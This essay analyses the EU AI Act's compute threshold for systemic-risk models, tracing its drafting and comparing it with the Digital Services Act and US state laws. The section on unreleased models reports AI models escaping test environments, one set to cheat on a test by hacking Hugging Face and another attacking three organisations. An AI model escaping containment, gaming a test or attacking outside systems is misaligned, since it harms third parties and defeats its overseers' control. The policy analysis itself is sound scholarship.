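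Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his warnings about catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Markus Anderljung, first author of the July 2023 paper that had suggested a compute threshold, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Researchers who had supplied part of the knowledge behind the category also helped write the duties that followed from it.

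The list became narrower as the drafting went on. The first draft, of November 2024, named six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft of the Code of Practice, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company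 makes the initial judgement about whether its model poses any.

The Act's wording may explain why discrimination left the main list. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and small models can discriminate too. The drafters' own expertise or pressure from companies may also explain the change. To choose between these explanations, an analyst would have to match the comments on each draft, by date and author, with the changes in the next one. Without those comments, the analyst can tell only when the change was made.

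The broader language remained in use elsewhere. The Commission's guidelines, published in the same month as the final Code, give fundamental rights, safety and loss of control as examples of systemic risk, according to EUbusiness's summary. In November 2026 the scientific panel planned its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". This list adds only socio-technical risks to the Code's four, but the term is vague enough to include discrimination again.

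### Representations: what the regulator can see

Officials in Brussels learn about a model mostly from documents its developer has written. The notification under Article 52 must contain the information needed to show that the model has met the threshold. A company that has signed the Code also sends the AI Office a model report describing the model, the tests on it, and why the company considers the risk acceptable. The report is due when the model goes on the market, so it does little to help officials see what happens before then. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post.

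The AI Office has since begun to ask providers for information about topics other than training compute. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says they concerned how providers protect their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were about escapes from containment.

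The threshold may help determine which companies officials question, but officials are now judging the risk by other evidence. If the Commission used what it learned to add incidents to the criteria for designation, that would be strong evidence of co-production, because the category would have led officials to collect the knowledge that then changed it.

### What developers did

Of the category's possible effects, its influence on developers is the one analysts are most likely to assume without evidence. One such claim is that companies keep models just below 10^25 operations to avoid the extra duties. If they did, unusually many models should fall slightly under the threshold and unusually few slightly above it, much as taxpayers' reported incomes cluster below the point where a higher rate begins. The data are too rough for this test. Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's compute,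 and if an estimate of 8 × 10^24 is wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. A company may also build a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. Planning documents or interviews could settle the question, but until an analyst has them, the claim should stay marked as unknown.

Leading developers say little about training compute, but the Act may not be the cause, even though it gave them a reason to hide the figure. OpenAI withheld the compute used for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the negotiators had drafted a threshold, and cited competition and safety. Meta announced in July 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. The Act requires companies to document compute for the regulator but not to publish it. To tell whether the Act changed public disclosure, an analyst would need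 to compare what the same developers published before and after August 2025.

Counting the models above the threshold is no simpler. The best source is the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) of the Act requires the European Commission to publish, with the date of each entry, although the Commission must protect trade secrets in it. Outside estimates can substitute for the list, but they go out of date quickly. In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models that it believed had crossed 10^25, and Bertuzzi's report of April 2026 pointed to tens more. The requests of August 2026 went to more than 30 providers, but that figure counts companies rather than models above the threshold. Even an exact count would mostly reflect larger training budgets and cheaper computing, so a rise in it would be weak evidence of the law's effect.

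### Is an unreleased model covered?

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Google later disclosed a similar incident with Gemini. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Lawyers now disagree about whether the Act applies to such a model.

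The disagreement predates the incidents. In December 2025, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* called the matter an open question and set out arguments on both sides. Apollo, which itself evaluates AI models, concluded that the Act probably covers most models that a company uses internally.

| Provision | Argument that the Act does not apply | Argument that it does |
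|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a), scope | Covers models only when companies place them on the market | Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once it is part of a system in service |
| Article 2(6), science | Exempts models built and used solely for scientific research | Research aimed at a product does not qualify |
| Article 2(8), testing | Exempts research, testing and development before release | The exemption ends when a company puts the model to use, even internally |

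Recital 97 supports Apollo's side less than the table suggests, because it also says that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 3(63) causes a further difficulty, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and prototyping.

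The compute threshold makes the problem worse because a developer can estimate compute in advance, so its duty to notify the Commission may begin before training ends. Yet on a strict reading of Article 3(63), a model still in development is not a general-purpose AI model. The threshold thus identifies a model during training, while much of the Act treats it as existing only once it is for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" for this reason.

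The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a broadcaster's report that an unnamed official described a narrower policy in October. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the Act clearly does not cover testing, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

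The two official statements are compatible if the duties begin with training but the Commission acts only when someone outside the company is affected. That policy would still leave the most capable models largely unsupervised until something went wrong. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which may avoid the question. And if Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover OpenAI's conduct with that model.

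For a co-productionist, each side's definition of an unreleased model also says who should be in charge of it. If the model is an experiment, its developer is responsible for it under ordinary law, whereas if it is a product, the Commission's authority begins at release. The Commission reportedly compares the escaped agent to a virus that has escaped from a laboratory. On that description, public authority begins when the danger escapes, whether or not anyone intended to sell anything.

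The investigation is poor evidence for the category's influence. Bot Mutiny also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from the same two companies on 14 October, although American federal law has no category for models with systemic risk. If the EU's category has an effect of its own, it will be in how the EU draws the line between a test and a product. As of 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A decision would have to state which provisions apply to an unreleased model. An analyst could then check whether developers began to notify the European Commission of internal models they had not previously disclosed.

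## Checking the account against rival explanations and other jurisdictions

After tracing the origins and effects of the 10^25 threshold, an analyst has an account in which science and politics influence each other. A simpler account might explain the same events. The third step is therefore to compare the co-productionist account with its rivals and work out what we would expect to see if each were true.

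### Three simpler explanations

The simplest explanation is that the threshold is an imperfect technical filter. Lawmakers wanted to regulate dangerous models but could not measure danger, so they chose the nearest thing they could measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advises lawmakers to start from a stated goal and to replace the metric, not just the number, when the metric stops serving that goal. If this explanation is right, thresholds should move as the evidence about compute changes, and governments with the same goal should choose similar ones.

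The threshold may instead be a political bargain over whose companies the law covers. If so, we should expect it to spare companies with influence over legislators, and to move when that influence changes, whatever the research shows.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, offers a third explanation, which draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann described law, science and politics as separate systems of communication, each with its own terms. He thought law's main function was to keep expectations stable, so that people know what they may demand of one another even when someone breaks a rule. Carey argues that the AI Act's "systemic risk" category does the opposite by writing lawmakers' uncertainty about what general-purpose models would do into law. If Carey is right, we would expect definitions to stay open, thresholds to stay provisional, and other people to end up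 making the decisions that lawmakers postponed.

### What follows if the Act turns uncertainty into law

Carey derives three consequences and discusses one at greatest length, that uncertainty becomes a permanent part of the law. Some of this uncertainty is scientific, because courts and regulators need expert knowledge about systemic risk before much of it exists. They have to find experts, decide whom to believe and write the answers into rules, and those answers may later look wrong. EU fisheries law, for example, regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the policy because catching the large fish removed the stock most likely to breed more large fish.

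The rest of the uncertainty is regulatory. Carey takes from the legal scholar Julia Black the point that detailed rules adapt badly to surprises, and adds that loose rules leave companies unsure what the regulator will require. He finds both faults in the AI Act, which combines a loose definition of high-impact capabilities with a rigid compute threshold. The definition and the threshold both use past models as their benchmark, so any revision comes too late for the models that made it necessary. Carey concludes that lawmakers put off the real decision, about which risks to prevent, and he calls such law, in Luhmann's phrase, an "empty formula-like obscurity". This goes too far in one respect, because a developer can estimate its compute in advance and so can work out from the threshold when its duties will begin, though not which harms it must prevent.

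Carey also mistakes 10^25 for a rate in operations per second, when it is a total number of operations. A computer that ran at that rate would need ten billion chips that each performed 10^15 operations per second. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same mistake. Carey's argument still holds after the correction, but a total depends on how long a developer trains its model as well as on its hardware.

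As a further consequence, companies acquire much of the job of defining systemic risk. They test their own models and were among the more than one thousand participants in the consultation on the Code of Practice. Because companies have most of the expertise, Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can quantify. He points to the Code's third draft, which had moved fundamental rights to an optional list. He also cites research finding that codes of conduct helped the online gambling industry develop its own morality. The final Code kept most of the third draft's ordering, but independent experts wrote the Code, so the evidence fits delegation to experts at least as well as delegation to companies.

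The last consequence Carey describes is a gap between models and systems. In the Act, a model is the trained mathematical core, which can do nothing by itself, and a system is the product that people use. The heaviest duties for general-purpose AI fall on the provider of a model with systemic risk. A company that builds a system on that model has mostly transparency duties, unless the system has one of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment. Suppose a company builds a general advice chatbot on such a model, and millions of people consult it before an election. Any harm to the election would come through the chatbot, yet the chatbot might count as a minor risk under the law. Carey admits that the remedy, placing duties on every company that builds on a model, would burden small firms and scatter responsibility.

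Carey draws on earlier sociological work that finds a related difficulty with fundamental rights. Regulators of older technologies tried to keep scientific and political judgements apart. Engineers estimated the chance of a nuclear accident, and politicians then decided whether to accept it. That separation fails when a right is at risk. Courts weigh privacy, for instance, against other rights and aims case by case, and they accept some restrictions as proportionate. Classifying an AI system as a high risk to rights therefore already involves ranking some values above others.

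Negotiators argued over what to include in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and no rule derives the list from the rights it is supposed to protect. The systemic risk category adds the question of scale. The Act presents this classification as a matter of benchmarks and indicators, but someone still has to judge when an effect on democracy is serious. The Act's aim of trustworthy AI is circular. People are supposed to trust AI systems because the systems respect their rights, but they need that trust only because the systems might violate those rights.

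Much of Carey's account is close to co-production, and he even cites Jasanoff when he writes that the legal system constructs the knowledge it uses. But he describes how law takes in uncertain science, and says little about whether researchers then change what they measure. The Commission's 2025 study on measuring cumulative compute is an example of such a change, because researchers took up a technical question that a legal duty had come to depend on. One study is limited evidence, but co-production explains this one better than Carey's version of systems theory does.

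### Two EU laws, two ideas of systemic risk

The EU also regulates systemic risk in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers online platforms and search engines. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare it with the AI Act in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and uses no compute threshold. Those services must assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children.

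Hacker and colleagues find that the AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly in two ways. First, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They would prefer a wider reading, but conclude that the most advanced models must raise the risk well above the level of older ones. So if old and new models discriminate equally, discrimination is not a systemic risk, however common it is. Yet people have used image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, a requirement that is hard to apply to harm to human dignity or the environment.

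Both laws rest on the same treaty article about the internal market, and the Commission enforces both against the largest companies, so a general European attitude to risk can't explain why one law counts users and the other counts operations. The filter explanation accounts for the difference better, since lawmakers were concerned with the spread of content in one case and with capability in the other. A co-productionist can add that frontier researchers had already described danger as a property of the most capable models, so lawmakers adopted this view of the problem along with the measure. That inference is drawn from the chronology in the earlier sections, and Hacker and colleagues do not make it.

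Their own proposal somewhat supports the filter explanation. It would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate. Lawmakers could then limit duties to models above a compute threshold to have a clear rule, spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, without implying that smaller models are safe.

### What other jurisdictions chose

Jasanoff compares how different societies deal with the same phenomenon, because shared science cannot by itself explain why they treat it differently. The intelligence test that Americans took up, for instance, came from France. The compute threshold has also spread from one jurisdiction to another. Maldonado's think-tank commentary, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the American laws in the table below. By contrast, Japan's 2025 law on promoting AI contains no compute threshold.

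| Law | Compute threshold | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | None based on company size, but a provider can contest the classification |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | California's wording | California's wording |
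| US federal draft, the Great American AI Act | Matches California | Matches California |
| Japan, AI promotion law | None | None |

Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for either figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research shows that models above 10^26 are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, wanted the figure to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Commission officials said that the EU's criterion was meant to include important generative models. Lawmakers with different goals could therefore choose different filters based on the same science, but the filter explanation does not explain those goals. It also implies that lawmakers will have to revise the American figure as more models exceed it. According to Maldonado, the first model crossed 10^26 in February 2025, and the research group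 Epoch AI projects more than 200 notable models above it by 2030.

Bargaining only partly explains the EU's threshold of 10^25. In December 2023, the models that outside experts placed above it were mostly or entirely American, which would have suited European governments. But a threshold of 10^26 would have protected France's Mistral for longer, and negotiators chose the lower figure even though France had opposed binding rules.

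California's revenue test is better explained as a bargain, because it spares start-ups even though revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. American legal habit could also explain it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that American regulators commonly regulate companies rather than particular products in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They propose a trigger such as a developer's annual spending on AI research or computing. They also point to dangers that do not come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems.

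A co-productionist would say that the EU law treats the model as the source of danger, while the California law partly treats the company as the source. A provider in the EU can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model is an exception, and small developers in California can avoid the strictest rules. The contrast resembles those in Jasanoff's work, but two statutes can't establish a lasting difference in political culture. To do that, an analyst would have to find the same contrast in other fields of European and American regulation.

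New York's amendments are harder to explain as improvements to a filter. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are trained to imitate a larger model and can inherit much of its behaviour at a fraction of the cost. A compute threshold can easily miss such models, yet New York dropped this provision, along with a requirement that training compute cost at least $100 million, and adopted California's language. The simplest explanation, to which co-production adds nothing, is that legislators wanted to match California, perhaps to spare companies a second set of rules.

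Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style*, would expect such borrowing. They argue that the EU's attempt to anticipate risks with comprehensive rules makes those rules hard to adapt, whereas the United States intervenes when specific risks are clearly present, and its states learn from and imitate one another. They find the American approach more stringent in practice because it is easier to enforce. The frontier laws fit this pattern less well, since legislators wrote them to prevent catastrophes that had not yet happened. The EU's threshold is also an imperfect fit, since the Commission can amend it, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

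The EU's choice of harms fits co-production best. American frontier laws deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, and leave discrimination and surveillance to other statutes that regulate how people use AI. The EU put fundamental rights in the same definition as public safety. Neither research on compute nor a dispute over which companies to cover gives a reason to do this. The history Frahm and Schiølin describe offers one, because the EU had already used human dignity and autonomy to justify its authority over AI.

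Japan is an easy case for the filter explanation because its law places no special duties on frontier developers and so needs no threshold to identify them. Japan's example is still evidence against the idea that the science of AI requires every government to set one.

### Can evidence count against co-production?

Jasanoff asks for illustrations of co-production rather than proof, so an analyst may always be able to find good ones. She answers that co-production is only one way to account for the relations between science and society and does not exclude competing explanations. This makes her claim more modest, but it does not prevent an analyst from choosing only favourable cases.

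Evidence can count against a particular co-productionist account. If negotiators' notes showed that a new test result had led them to cut the threshold to 10^25, and the law had no later effect on research, the filter explanation would be enough. Analysts should also report cases where co-production adds nothing, such as New York's amendments.

Critics also ask whether the idiom guides policy or only redescribes it. In the polemic *Constructive Critique*, the independent scholar Sudall (2022) complains that researchers in Jasanoff's field claim only to describe but prescribe anyway. One of his examples is the comparative study of Covid-19 responses that Jasanoff wrote with dozens of colleagues.

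Jasanoff concedes that co-production is better suited to interpreting than to intervening, and says it is predictive only in something like the way good history is. But she also gives an example of people using the idea. A French association of muscular dystrophy patients collected data and changed how people spoke about research, so that patients and their families became partners in the research as well as its subjects.

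A co-production analysis of the compute threshold can identify options that lawmakers passed over, such as a test based on the number of users, but it can't determine whether they should raise the threshold. To decide that, they need a goal and evidence about which models threaten it, as Bommasani and colleagues advise, and neither depends on co-production.

Sudall's other complaint is that co-production makes science too social and neglects physical constraints and the unequal influence of the people involved. Public arguments about mobile phones, for example, do not change what the phones' radiation does to the body. Part of his criticism concerns negotiation among stakeholders, which is the weak sense of co-production, not Jasanoff's.

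Jasanoff has a good answer on unequal influence, since she criticises Latour for saying too little about who wins and who loses. Her answer on physical constraints is less complete. She gives neither nature nor society priority, and she accepts that science is culturally unique. But she says its special character arises from repeated encounters with other forms of life, which does not explain why some claims survive testing and others fail. Prediction error falls as training compute rises, whatever lawmakers decide, and an account of the threshold has to include that fact.

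### Why "made jointly" does not mean "arbitrary" or "false"

A category that politics helped to make is not necessarily a fiction, because people's reasons for producing a piece of knowledge do not settle whether it is true. The chemical analysis that justified lower payments to small planters in Mauritius suited the factories, but that does not make the chemistry wrong.

Training compute also combines choices with facts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that lawmakers have to settle when they define it, such as whether to count the extra computation when a training run fails and restarts, or whether a model that keeps learning after release keeps adding to its total. Two American states could settle these differently, and a model could then fall under one state's law but not the other's. Once lawmakers have chosen a rule, a model's total under that rule is a fact, which a developer can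 miscalculate or lie about. Whether compute predicts capability is also a factual question that researchers can test.

The threshold's exact position is arbitrary in the way that a voting age of 18 is, since nothing important separates 10^25 from 1.1 × 10^25. But not every number would have worked. In 2023, a threshold of 10^22 would have covered models that used a thousandth as much compute, and one of 10^28 would have covered no existing model. Carey calls the threshold arbitrary for a different reason. He objects that lawmakers never decided which risks it should prevent, and they could answer that objection by specifying those risks.

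Co-production does not count in a category's favour either. Institutions can adopt a measure, enforce it and collect data with it for years even if it is a poor guide to the harm they want to prevent, as may have happened with the EU's rules on fishing nets.
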